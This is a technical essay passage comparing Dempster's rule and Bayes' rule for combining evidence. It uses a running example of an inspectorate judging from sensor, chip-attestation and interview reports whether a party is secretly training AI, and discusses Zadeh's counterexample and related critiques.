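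The match also gives discounting a Bayesian interpretation. A mass of m on violation, with the rest on the frame, has the same effect as an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − m). The sensor's alarm has a ratio of 40 before discounting, about 8 with a reliability of r = 0.9, and about 2 with r = 0.5. A reliability of r caps the ratio at 1/(1 − r), so with r = 0.9 no alarm can have a ratio above 10, however rare the layer's false alarms are. An inspectorate that would reject this cap in a Bayesian analysis should also reject r = 0.9.

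The two rules still agree when the detection rates are uncertain. An analyst who gives each rate its own flat prior can use the average rate, 0.5, directly in the mass formulas. With a 1% prior on violation, Dempster's rule then gives 6.6%, the same as the Bayesian average.

### Adding a prior

A 1% prior can enter Dempster's rule as another source, with 0.01 on violation and 0.99 on compliance. Multiplying these by the plausibilities of 0.704 and 0.314 gives 0.0070 and 0.3105, which rescale to a 2.2% probability of violation, the same as the first Bayesian answer.

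Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, prove that the two rules give the same answer for sources that put all their mass on single hypotheses. The prior must enter the combination exactly once, and every other source must supply likelihoods rescaled to sum to one. In one of their examples, 10% of people have Covid-19, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a positive result for 20% of healthy people. After a positive test, both rules give a one-in-three chance of infection.

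Unlike Bayes' rule, Dempster's rule still works without a prior, but this advantage disappears if the inspectorate announces the normalised plausibility, 0.692, as the probability of violation. A Bayesian would reach that figure only by assuming, before seeing any reports, that the party was as likely to be cheating as not. The inspectorate can avoid this assumption by publishing the combined likelihood ratio of 2.245 instead and letting readers apply their own priors.

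An inspectorate that uses a precise prior also loses the interval between belief and plausibility. The prior puts no mass on the whole frame, so the combined result doesn't either, and the belief and plausibility of violation are both 0.022.

### What the width of the interval means

Without a prior, violation has a belief of 0.686 and a plausibility of 0.704. The gap between them comes from how the analyst coded the reports. It is not a margin of error for the untested layers, because the calculation treated their assumed detection rates as exact.

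Many mass functions have the same plausibility ratio. The formulas above leave as much mass on the frame as that ratio allows, while Xu and colleagues' coding leaves none. An analyst could also multiply the three likelihood ratios first and code the product, 2.245, as if it came from a single alarm. The results for violation are:

| Coding of the three reports | Belief | Plausibility | Normalised plausibility | Pignistic probability |
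|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, with the most mass on the frame | 0.686 | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
| Separately, with no mass on the frame | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Together, as one report | 0.555 | 1 | 0.692 | 0.777 |

Only the normalised plausibility is the same each time. The same evidence can give an interval that is a single point or one that covers nearly half the scale. *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* (Walley, 1987) identifies the codings for which Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' rule when combining independent observations. Walley concluded that Dempster's rule is "not generally suitable" for combining independent observations, or for combining a prior with observations.

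That verdict is too harsh if an inspectorate needs only the ratio between two hypotheses, which all three codings preserve, but fair if it wants to publish the interval. An inspectorate that publishes the interval should choose the coding in advance and be able to trace most of the interval's width to discounts it can justify. The Bayesian range of 0 to 34% is easier to interpret because its width comes directly from letting the detection rates vary.

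### Two ways to read a probability

In the running case, the pignistic probability of violation is 0.686 plus half of the 0.018 mass on the frame, or 0.695. This hardly differs from the normalised plausibility of 0.692, because little mass remains on the frame. Smets, who proposed the pignistic method, held that mass functions should be converted to probabilities only when someone has to make a decision.

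The gap grows if the analyst also uses pignistic probabilities to set the masses. From even odds, a likelihood ratio of 40 gives a 97.6% probability of violation. To match that with the sensor's pignistic probability, the analyst puts 0.951 on violation and 0.049 on the frame. But the alarm's plausibility ratio is then only 20.5, so Dempster's rule uses about half the correct ratio. In general, masses set this way turn a likelihood ratio of L into a plausibility ratio of (L + 1)/2.

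Setting all three layers' masses this way raises the pignistic probability of violation from 0.695 to 0.737. With a 1% prior, the result is 2.6% instead of 2.2%. The error is larger when the layers agree. If all three had alarmed, the probability that the party was innocent would be 3.4% instead of 0.5%. The choice of masses can also determine which framework appears better, as Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) found in a robot-mapping experiment reported in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*.

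Cobb and Shenoy give an example, originally from Delmotte and Smets, in which the choice reverses the conclusion. Thirty sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven good sensors each work with probability 0.99, and 19 cheap ones each work with probability 0.9. Nobody knows how a broken sensor's report relates to the target. Ten good sensors and one cheap one report a friend, while one good sensor and 18 cheap ones report a foe.

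Suppose the analyst puts a mass of 0.99 on what a good sensor indicates, 0.9 on what a cheap one indicates, and the rest on the frame. A good sensor then has a ratio of 100 and a cheap one a ratio of 10. Friend has nine more good sensors on its side, whose ratios multiply to 10¹⁸, and foe has 17 more cheap ones, whose ratios multiply to 10¹⁷. The combined odds are therefore 10 to 1 for friend. If the analyst instead converts each sensor's masses to pignistic probabilities before combining them, the ratios become 199 and 19, and the combined odds are about 11 to 1 for foe.

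Cobb and Shenoy conclude that the pignistic method is inconsistent with Dempster's rule. They are right, but the inconsistency does not show that the target is a friend. If broken sensors report friend or foe at random with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives ratios of 199 and 19, and the verdict is foe. Ratios of 100 and 10 are correct if every broken sensor was certain to give the report it gave. The verdict therefore depends on how broken sensors behave, which is unknown in the example.

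Smets's procedure, which converts only the final result, would also favour friend. Cobb and Shenoy object that decisions and inference alternate in practice, so there is no final point at which to convert. The objection is weaker for an inspectorate, which can calculate a probability to decide on its next inspection, then return to the stored masses when new reports arrive. *Plato's Cave in the Dempster-Shafer land*, a 2017 conference paper, proposes reconciling the two methods by applying the plausibility method to changes in belief and the pignistic method to the resulting state of belief.

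### Reports that cannot tell hypotheses apart

With three or more hypotheses, a mass function can support a pair of them without dividing the support between the two. Cobb and Shenoy discuss an example from Smets and Kennes in which a mafia boss tosses a fair coin to choose an assassin. Heads means Mary, and tails means either Peter or Paul, but nobody knows how the boss chooses between the two men. The mass function therefore puts 0.5 on Mary and 0.5 on the pair {Peter, Paul}.

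The pignistic probabilities are 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each man. The normalised plausibilities are 1/3 for each suspect, since all three have a plausibility of 1/2. The plausibility method does poorly here, because the coin toss fixes Mary's probability at 1/2. Cobb and Shenoy respond that someone who bets on pignistic probabilities could also lose systematically if the boss always prefers Peter. But the boss's preference affects only how the other 1/2 is divided between the two men, and the story gives no information about that.

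The plausibility method does better when more evidence arrives. Suppose Peter turns out to have an alibi. Dempster's rule then gives Mary and Paul 1/2 each, as does updating the normalised plausibilities by Bayes' rule, but updating the pignistic probabilities in the same way gives Mary 2/3.

A fuller Bayesian analysis would treat the boss's preference as unknown. If q is the probability that the boss chooses Peter after tails, Mary's probability after the alibi is 1/(2 − q), which rises from 1/2 to 1 as q goes from 0 to 1. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, the lower end of this range, which is correct only if the boss was certain to choose Paul after tails. The pignistic answer assumes q = 1/2.

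An inspectorate faces a similar problem if it divides violation into prohibited training and other undeclared work. If none of the three layers' reports can distinguish the two, the mass of 0.686 goes to the pair, and each kind of violation has a plausibility of 0.704. Rescaling the plausibilities to sum to 1 gives each kind 0.41 and compliance 0.18. This raises the total probability of violation from 0.69 to 0.82, although only the list of hypotheses has changed. The pignistic probability of violation changes only from 0.695 to 0.698.

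This happens because normalised plausibility acts like a prior spread equally over the listed hypotheses. Splitting violation into two kinds gives violation two-thirds of that prior instead of half. Cobb and Shenoy acknowledge the general problem. In one of their examples, a hypothesis has a probability of 0.588 if the analyst drops an irrelevant distinction before converting to probabilities, and 0.625 if they drop it afterwards. An inspectorate can avoid the problem by merging the kinds of violation first, or by stating its prior for each.

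### What the identity means

Researchers agree on most of this arithmetic but not on what it implies about the two theories. In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) distinguished between reading a belief function as a generalised probability, with belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits, and reading it as a representation of evidence. They argued that updating makes sense for a generalised probability, while combining by Dempster's rule makes sense only for evidence. In their view, many of the reported problems with belief functions come from confusing the two readings.

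The running case shows how serious that confusion can be. Suppose the inspectorate puts the prior probability of violation between 1% and 10%. Updating each possible prior by Bayes' rule gives a range of 2.2% to 20%. The inspectorate could instead code the prior as 0.01 on violation, 0.90 on compliance and 0.09 on the frame, so that belief and plausibility match the two limits. Dempster's rule then gives violation a belief of 0.181 and a plausibility of 0.186. Almost all the uncertainty about the prior has disappeared, and the result is close to the top of the correct range. By Halpern and Fagin's distinction, the error was to combine the limits on the prior as if they were a piece of evidence.

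Researchers also dispute whether Dempster's rule generalises Bayes' rule. Jean Dezert, Albena Tchamova and two colleagues denied it in *Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* (2013). They argued that the two rules agree only if the sources put all their mass on single hypotheses and the prior is either uniform or vacuous.

Their argument assumes that each source supplies a posterior probability, which already includes the prior. In one example, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 20%, and three sources separately give posteriors of 10%, 50% and 60%. Removing the prior from each posterior leaves likelihood ratios of 0.44, 4 and 6, and Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 73%. If an analyst uses Dempster's rule to combine the prior with all three posteriors, the prior counts four times and the result is 4%.

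Xu and colleagues reply that the problem is in the inputs. Dempster's rule also gives 73% in this example when the analyst enters the prior once and codes the sources by their likelihoods. In *Erratum of paper entitled On the Validity of Dempster's Fusion Rule*, Dezert and Tchamova have since corrected their Bayesian figure to 73% and withdrawn a claim that Bayesian results depend on how the analyst groups the sources. They still object that Dempster's rule treats the prior as "a simple additional source".

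Xu and colleagues have the stronger argument, because Dempster's rule does not require posteriors as inputs. But Dezert and colleagues identified a real danger for an inspectorate that receives conclusions from national intelligence agencies. Suppose three agencies each start from a 1% prior, examine independent evidence and report a 10% probability of violation. Each agency's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11, so the combined evidence justifies a probability of 93%. Combining the three reported probabilities by Dempster's rule gives 0.14%. A Bayesian who multiplied the posteriors would make the same mistake, so the inspectorate should ask each agency for its prior or, better, its likelihood ratio.

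*Dempster's combination is a special case of Bayes' rule* (Mahler, 2011) reverses the claim that Bayes' rule is a special case of Dempster's, at least for updating on measurements. The two claims are compatible. Dempster's rule reduces to Bayes' rule when one source is a prior and the others are likelihoods. It is also ordinary conditioning applied to the probabilities of which sources are reliable. When Betty and Sally contradict each other, for example, discarding the case in which both are reliable and rescaling the others is what Bayes' rule requires.

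Maskell uses larger Bayesian models to reproduce the behaviour of two theories that developed from Dempster–Shafer, including Smets's. Treating the mafia boss's preference as an unknown q is a small example of such a model. Maskell also shows how a Bayesian system can report ignorance, by including "either A or B" among the possible decisions and assigning it a reward. An inspectorate could do the same with "undetermined" and choose it when neither violation nor compliance is probable enough.

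Maskell describes the belief-function methods as approximations that reduce computation, and accepts that some systems may need them. An inspectorate with three layers does not need them for that reason, since either calculation fits on a page. Belief functions may still save it from having to specify the larger model, because an analyst can put mass on {Peter, Paul} without saying anything about q. But once Peter has an alibi, Dempster's rule gives the answer for q = 0, and the analyst may not notice that the result now depends on a value of q that nobody chose.

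## Zadeh's counterexample and other anomalies under conflict

When Dempster's rule combines the three layers of the running case, it discards 92% of the product of their masses as contradictory and scales up the rest about twelvefold. Critics have objected since 1979 that this rescaling can give absurd results, and some have rejected the theory for that reason. Bayes' rule gives the same result in most of their examples, so the examples are poor grounds for preferring one framework to the other. They show which inputs an inspectorate should never use in either framework.

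### Two doctors and a brain tumour

Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, gave the best-known example in a 1979 memorandum. He continued his criticism in *AI Magazine*, first in a 1984 review of Shafer's book and then in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986).

Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor puts a mass of 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. Their masses multiply as follows:

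| | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801, contradictory | 0.0099, contradictory |
| First doctor: tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099, contradictory | 0.0001, tumour |

The conflict mass K is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the remaining 0.0001, all of which is assigned to a tumour, to 1. The combined result is therefore that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors thought this very unlikely. Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, remark that no rational brain surgeon would operate based on this result.

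An inspectorate could make the same mistake. Suppose its frame lists compliance, an undeclared run at a declared site, and a run at a hidden site. Chip attestation assigns 0.99 to compliance and 0.01 to a hidden site, while the current sensor assigns 0.99 to an undeclared run at the declared site and 0.01 to a hidden site. Dempster's rule then assigns a belief of 1 to the hidden site. Inspectors who acted on this result would leave the declared site, where the sensor raised the alarm, and search the rest of the country.

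### Why Bayes' rule gives the same answer

Now read the doctors' numbers as likelihoods. The first doctor's findings are 99 times as probable with meningitis as with a tumour, and impossible with concussion. The second doctor's findings are impossible with meningitis. The products are:

- meningitis: 0.99 × 0 = 0
- concussion: 0 × 0.99 = 0
- tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Any prior that gives a tumour a nonzero probability now leads to certainty that the patient has one, because each doctor assigns zero probability to the other's preferred diagnosis.

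If the zeros are true, the answer is correct. When a scan that could not have missed a concussion and a laboratory test that could not have missed meningitis both come back negative, the patient must have a tumour, however rare tumours are. The result seems absurd because we suspect that one of the doctors is wrong to assign a zero, and the inputs don't allow for that possibility.

Zadeh blamed the rescaling instead. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1986), Zadeh and Ralescu question whether rescaling is valid, particularly for ordinary probability distributions. Zadeh treated a mass function as a summary of a database table. If a table gives each employee's age as a range, belief in "under 30" is the share of employees whose whole range lies below 30. Zadeh conjectured that we can combine two such summaries only if a single table could match both. No group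 of patients could be 99% meningitis cases and 99% concussion cases, so on this view nobody should combine the doctors' reports.

In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen replied that each mass function is conditional on its own evidence. For example, a company's accountants and its Californian staff can have different age distributions without contradiction, and both distributions may help us estimate the ages of its Californian accountants. This reading suits an inspectorate, whose layers supply different evidence about one site. But it doesn't avoid the conclusion that the patient has a tumour. If the probability of concussion is zero given the first doctor's findings, it is also zero given both doctors' findings, whether or not the two are independent.

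### Allowing for a mistaken doctor

Rolf Haenni argued in a 2005 conference paper that the problem in Zadeh's example comes from how it represents the doctors, not from Dempster's rule. One remedy he proposed was to discount both doctors' reports.

Even a 1% doubt is enough. With a reliability of 0.99, the first doctor's masses become 0.9801 on meningitis, 0.0099 on a tumour and 0.01 on the whole frame. The second doctor's change in the same way, with concussion in place of meningitis. The products that survive are:

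- meningitis: 0.9801 × 0.01 = 0.0098
- concussion: 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0098
- tumour: 0.0099² + 2 × 0.0099 × 0.01 = 0.0003
- whole frame: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Rescaling gives 0.49 for meningitis, 0.49 for concussion and 0.015 for a tumour, with 0.005 left on the whole frame. The matching Bayesian calculation replaces each likelihood x with 0.99x + 0.01, which assumes that an unreliable doctor would have given the same report whatever the disease. With an even prior, the posterior probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

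Other degrees of doubt give these results under Dempster's rule:

| Doubt about each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | under 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | under 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.009 | 0.11 |

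In *DSmT*, Dezert and Smarandache reject Haenni's reply, arguing that Zadeh stipulated two fully reliable doctors, so discounting them solves a different problem. They also ask why Haenni discounted by 20% rather than 15% or 22%.

The second complaint matters little here, because belief in a tumour is about 0.009 at all three rates. The verdict is sensitive to the exact amount of doubt only when that doubt is below about one in a thousand. Nobody could estimate a doubt that small, but an untested layer warrants more doubt than that anyway.

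Their first complaint is harder to sustain. If both doctors are fully reliable, and a zero means that a disease is impossible, then the patient does have a tumour, so we cannot accept those assumptions and also call the verdict absurd. Dezert and Smarandache seem to have a weaker kind of reliability in mind. They describe two professors who assess the same student, one as very good and the other as very bad. Both may be right if one is judging mathematics and the other English. But then they are answering different questions, and their assessments would not conflict in a frame that listed the two subjects separately. The example therefore supports Haenni's view that the modelling is at fault.

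They make a better suggestion elsewhere, that the first doctor may be a specialist in meningitis and tumours and the second in concussion and tumours. A zero then means that the doctor never considered the disease. A tutorial for an R package that does belief-function calculations works through this case. It restricts each doctor's opinion to two diseases and assumes only that at least one doctor has named the right disease. This puts a mass of 0.9801 on the pair {meningitis, concussion}, 0.0099 on each of the pairs that include a tumour, and 0.0001 on a tumour alone. Normalised plausibility is then 0.495 each for meningitis and concussion, and 0.01 for a tumour.

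The replacement rule that Dezert and Smarandache recommend gives the same masses. The two sides therefore agree on a sensible answer but disagree about whether to reach it by changing the model or the rule. For an inspectorate, changing the model has the advantage of recording the reason, for example that an attestation system cannot detect chips it was never fitted to.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit. It had three lamps, one for each disease, and two branches, one for each doctor. They changed the masses in the example to 0.9 and 0.1. The first branch sent 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis lamp and 3.6 through the tumour lamp, and the second sent the same currents through the concussion and tumour lamps respectively. With both branches on, the meningitis, concussion and tumour lamps'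 shares of the current were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. They conclude that Dempster's rule does not match how nature behaves.

The circuit shows only that currents add, and evidence does not combine that way. If two independent tests each favour meningitis over a tumour by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. The circuit would still put 0.9 of the current through the meningitis lamp, however many tests agreed, so Bayes' rule would fail this experiment too.

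### How the list of hypotheses creates the zeros

The clash between the two doctors seems much less strange when there are two hypotheses. Suppose one layer assigns 0.99 to compliance and 0.01 to violation, and another does the reverse. The conflict mass is 0.98, almost as high as in Zadeh's example. The product of the two layers' masses is 0.0099 for each hypothesis, so Dempster's rule gives even odds. Bayes' rule gives the same result with an even prior, because the likelihood ratios of 99 and 1/99 cancel.

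When there are only two hypotheses and each layer assigns 99% to a different one, each layer's remaining 1% has to go to the hypothesis the other supports. If a third hypothesis is added, that 1% can go to it instead. Each layer then assigns zero to the hypothesis the other supports, so a strong but fallible report becomes an absolute exclusion. An analyst who adds "hidden site" to the frame may not notice that the meaning of the other numbers has changed.

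Merging hypotheses afterwards does not fix the problem. If the inspectorate merges the two kinds of violation in the monitoring version of Zadeh's example, violation becomes certain because the current sensor still gives compliance no mass. The analyst has to go back to each layer and check whether its report really rules out any hypothesis.

A report from an untested layer should never completely exclude either violation or compliance. With the mass formulas used for the running case, a silence excludes violation only if the detection rate d is exactly 1, and an alarm excludes compliance only if the false-alarm rate f is exactly 0. Nobody has shown that d = 1 for any layer, and no number of clean sessions could show that f = 0. Because neither hypothesis is excluded, the running case produces a reasonable answer despite a conflict mass of 0.92.

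### Infinite families of counterexamples

Dezert and Smarandache generalise Zadeh's example into several infinite families. In the first, the sources contradict each other completely. With four hypotheses, one source might put 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the third, while another puts 0.2 on the second and 0.8 on the fourth. K is then 1, and Dempster's rule requires dividing zero by zero.

The second family keeps Zadeh's pattern but varies the numbers. The 0.01 that each doctor gives to a tumour can be any number between 0 and 1, and the two doctors' numbers can differ, but Dempster's rule always gives the tumour a mass of 1. This happens even if each doctor divides the mass equally between a tumour and a second disease, which differs between the doctors. Dezert and Smarandache think the result of a sound rule should depend on the numbers, and prefer a mass of 0.25 on a tumour in that case.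 With any number of sources, if every hypothesis but one receives a zero from at least one source, the remaining hypothesis becomes certain. An inspectorate that allowed zeros would therefore run a greater risk of this result with each layer it added.

In the third family, the sources leave a little mass on a set of hypotheses instead of a single one. One source puts 0.99 on the first of four hypotheses and 0.01 on the pair {third, fourth}. The other puts 0.98 on the second and 0.02 on the same pair. All the combined mass goes to the pair. This is a strong claim because it rules out both hypotheses to which the sources gave most of their mass, although Dezert and Smarandache describe it as total ignorance. Mass on the whole frame would have prevented this, since the whole frame includes the hypothesis to which the other source gave most of its mass.

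Bayes' rule produces the same three families of anomalies. In the first, the reports are impossible under every hypothesis, so the posterior is also zero divided by zero. In the second, the only hypothesis not ruled out gets probability 1. In the third, the first two hypotheses are eliminated and the other two stay in the ratio of their priors. All three happen because a product that contains a zero stays zero whatever the later factors are.

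### A second report that changes nothing

Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, present an example that they consider more serious than Zadeh's because it works at any level of conflict. To restate it for monitoring, suppose an audit of chip sales concludes that every chip is at a declared site. The audit puts a mass of x on compliance and 1 − x on the pair {compliance, undeclared run at a declared site}. An intelligence agency then reports signs of a hidden site. Its report puts y on the same pair, z on the whole frame and the remaining 1 − y − z on a hidden site. The products are:

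- compliance: x × y + x × z = x(y + z)
- the pair: (1 − x) × y + (1 − x) × z = (1 − x)(y + z)
- conflict: K = 1 − y − z

Dempster's rule divides the first two products by 1 − K, which equals y + z. The results are x and 1 − x, the masses the audit supplied. If x is 0.6, compliance keeps a mass of 0.6 whether the agency puts 0.1 or 0.9 on a hidden site.

Tchamova and Dezert reject the obvious defence of the rule as fallacious. The defence is that the audit has ruled out a hidden site and the agency's report does not distinguish between the two remaining hypotheses, so the report adds nothing. In their view, this treats one source's partial knowledge as absolute truth and adjusts the other source to fit, although both are supposed to be equally reliable. They say that the rule gives the first source "dictatorial power". They also claim to prove that the theory contradicts itself, because the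 rule has no answer when two sources each exclude everything the other supports.

The defence is right about the arithmetic. Dempster's rule treats the sources alike, but the audit excludes a hypothesis and the agency excludes none. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the audit's findings are impossible with a hidden site, the agency's report cannot make that hypothesis possible again, and it leaves the ratio between the other two hypotheses unchanged. The alleged proof also does not reveal a contradiction in the theory. When two sources exclude each other's claims with certainty, at least one of them is wrong, and no method should produce an answer by assuming that both are right.

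Allowing for errors in the audit restores the agency's influence. With x = 0.6, y = 0.06 and z = 0.04, the agency assigns 0.9 to a hidden site. A 1% doubt about the audit raises belief in one from zero to 0.08, and a 10% doubt raises it to 0.47.

Tchamova and Dezert's example, unlike Zadeh's, shows that a low K can give false reassurance. If the agency puts only 0.1 on a hidden site, K is 0.1, but the agency's report still has no effect on the combined result. This is a problem for analysts who accept a combined result only if K is below a threshold, such as 0.7. Dezert and Smarandache had already called such thresholds arbitrary, since a conflict of 0.6999 would pass and one of 0.7001 would not. An inspectorate would do better to check what each layer's report rules out before combining the reports.

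### When later evidence stops counting

A zero from one source also affects how every later report is combined. In another example from Dezert and Smarandache, restated here for monitoring, one source puts 0.4 on compliance and 0.6 on a hidden site. A second puts 0.7 on compliance and 0.3 on an undeclared run at the declared site. Compliance is the only hypothesis they share, so combining the two reports makes it certain, although neither source was certain of it. A third source then puts 0.8 on an undeclared run and 0.2 on a hidden site. This completely contradicts the combined result, so K is 1 and the calculation stops, and a fourth report cannot restart it.

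Smets's version of the theory, which keeps the conflict mass instead of discarding it, also gets stuck, because after the third report all the mass represents contradiction and no later report can change that. Bayes' rule fails at the third report too, because every hypothesis then has a likelihood of zero. Statisticians' standard warning against this is Cromwell's rule, which is to avoid giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that evidence might later change.

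A milder problem can arise even when no source assigns zero to any outcome. Powell, Roberts and Marshall, in *Pitfalls for recursive iteration in set based fusion*, repeatedly combined weather forecasts that put 0.9 on snow and 0.1 on rain. After 25 forecasts they reversed the numbers, and the combined result took another 25 forecasts to react. They warn that this delay could be dangerous in critical decisions. In a second test, every forecast put 0.55 on snow and 0.45 on rain. They expected the result to stay uncertain, but it quickly approached certainty of snow.

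Because these forecasts put all their mass on single hypotheses, Bayes' rule with an even prior gives the same results. Each forecast in the second test multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so 23 of them bring the probability above 99%. That figure is correct if the forecasts are independent, because weak evidence accumulates, as the silent months did for polio in Nigeria, but it is far too high if they all come from the same data. A current sensor that gave a report of this strength every five seconds would bring the result above 99% in under two minutes, with little more evidence than a single reading provides.

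Powell and colleagues suggest capping the mass on any single hypothesis and returning the excess to the whole frame. With a cap of 0.99, three contrary forecasts at 0.9 would reverse the result. They concede that the cap can discard earlier evidence, so that one burst of noise outweighs a long record. Engineers who build Bayesian maps for robots use a similar cap, and Berlenko and Krinkin describe a common limit of about 0.99995 on the probability.

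An inspectorate has a better reason to limit the weight of old reports, because a party may comply for years and then start cheating. Discounting old evidence is a reasonable way to model a party whose behaviour can change, although Dezert and Smarandache call it ad hoc. In either framework, the inspectorate should base the discount rate on how quickly a violation could begin, not on how responsive it wants the result to be.

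### Ignorance that only shrinks

Under Dempster's rule, contradictory reports reduce the mass on the whole frame, which represents ignorance, although contradiction might be expected to leave an inspectorate less sure of what it knows. Berlenko and Krinkin prove that this reduction always occurs with two hypotheses, provided the new report has some content and both the earlier result and the new report leave some mass on the frame.

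The reason is simple. Let u be the mass on the frame before a report, and u′ the mass that the report itself leaves there. The new mass on the frame is

u × u′ ÷ (1 − K)

The share u′ of the report contradicts nothing, so all of it survives. Some of the report's other mass also survives, by combining with the mass u still on the frame. The surviving total, 1 − K, is therefore larger than u′, so the new mass on the frame is smaller than u. This holds however strongly the report contradicts earlier ones, and also with more than two hypotheses.

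Suppose an alarm puts 0.5 on violation and a silence puts 0.5 on compliance, with the rest on the frame in each case. The inspectorate starts from complete ignorance and receives equal numbers of both:

| Reports received | Belief in violation | Belief in compliance | Mass on the whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 alarm, 1 silence | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 alarms, 2 silences | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
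| 5 alarms, 5 silences | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.016 |
| 10 alarms, 10 silences | 0.4998 | 0.4998 | 0.0005 |

After 20 reports, the result is almost the same as if an analyst had excellent evidence that the chances are even, so it barely distinguishes ignorance from even odds. Robotics researchers had hoped to detect moving objects by looking for places on a map where ignorance stayed high. Berlenko and Krinkin point out that the level of ignorance is not enough to detect them, although its rate of change might be.

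A Bayesian analysis with fixed error rates is no better. The alarms and silences cancel, the probability of violation returns to the prior, and that number does not show that the layers contradicted one another.

A Bayesian analyst can learn from the contradictions by using a larger model that treats reliability as unknown and infers it from the reports. Suppose all 20 reports came from one layer watching an unchanging site, and that the layer is either accurate 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss. The sequence has probability 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ if the layer is accurate and 0.5²⁰ if it is useless, which makes it about 27,000 times as probable if the layer is useless. The analyst would then give the next alarm almost no weight. A belief-function analyst could do the same by adding the layer's reliability to the frame.

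### Beliefs and frequencies

In *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, first presented in 1985, John Lemmer argued that beliefs combined by the Dempster–Shafer method do not correspond to how often anything happens. He considered this a serious defect in a theory meant for practical use, because nobody could then test its numbers against observations. Bayes' rule does not face this objection in the same form.

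Lemmer's argument uses an urn with three types of ball. Type A is light and red, B is heavy and red, and C is heavy and blue. One sensor measures weight and the other measures colour, both without error. Suppose a third of the balls are of each type. The weight sensor shows that a third are A and two-thirds are B or C. The colour sensor shows that two-thirds are A or B and a third are C. Each result is a correct mass function for the urn, in the sense that belief and plausibility bound the true share of each type.

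Dempster's rule gives products of 2/9 for A, 4/9 for B and 2/9 for C, with 1/9 in conflict. After rescaling, the masses are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. All the mass is on single types, so belief equals plausibility and no interval remains that could include the true share of 1/3.

The mistake is treating the sensors as independent. The rule sets aside 1/9 for balls that are both light and blue, but the urn contains none. Accurate sensors can never contradict each other, so their readings across the urn must be related. Lemmer concludes that we cannot use Dempster's rule if we have observed the population accurately. He adds that the resulting ranges are no basis for calculating expected gains and losses, though he allows that another interpretation might avoid the problem.

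His example shows that the rule fails for combining summaries of a population, but not that it fails for every use. Both of his mass functions already include the shares of each type in the urn, so combining them counts those shares twice. Bayesians can make the same error, as in the example of the three intelligence agencies' posteriors. If the masses come from likelihoods and the prior is counted only once, the combined result is a real frequency whenever its inputs are.

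The objection still applies when an analyst leaves out the prior. In the running case, the belief and plausibility of violation are both around 0.7. If 1% of all parties cheat and the assumed error rates are right, however, only 2.2% of such parties would be violators. Most readers would mistake the interval between belief and plausibility for a range for the probability of violation, so an inspectorate that published it would have to explain that it is not one.

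The Bayesian figure of 2.2% is at least a predicted frequency, but an inspectorate with untested layers has not observed the prior or the detection rates used to calculate it.

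## What to do when layers contradict each other

In the running case, the sensor raises an alarm while attestation and the interviews do not. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules for combining conflicting reports. Before the inspectorate chooses one, it should ask why the layers disagree, because a fix that suits one cause can make the result worse if the cause is different.

### What a contradiction can mean

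| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A broken layer | The current probe has drifted out of calibration | Test the layer, then discount or remove its report |
| A deceived layer | The owner has stolen the chips' signing keys and forges the records | Treat the layer's silence as uninformative |
| A missing hypothesis | The chips are running a permitted test that nobody declared, but the frame lists only declared work and prohibited training | Add the hypothesis and score every report again |
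| Overconfident inputs | The detection rate of 0.9 for attestation was a guess | Leave more mass on the whole frame |

All four causes can produce the same conflict mass, K. If attestation raised no alarm because records were forged, discarding that evidence raises belief in violation from 0.69 to 0.96. If the sensor is broken, discarding its alarm lowers the belief to zero.

Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, makes a similar point about Zadeh's two doctors. Even if neither doctor is mistaken, whoever turned their opinions into numbers may have misunderstood them. Daniel supposes one doctor really meant 0.89 for concussion, with 0.10 on the whole frame, and the other meant 0.80 for meningitis, with 0.14 on the frame and a little on the pair {meningitis, tumour}. Dempster's rule then gives concussion 0.55, meningitis 0.35 and a tumour 0.013. Daniel concludes that analysts must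 describe the reason for a conflict as well as its size.

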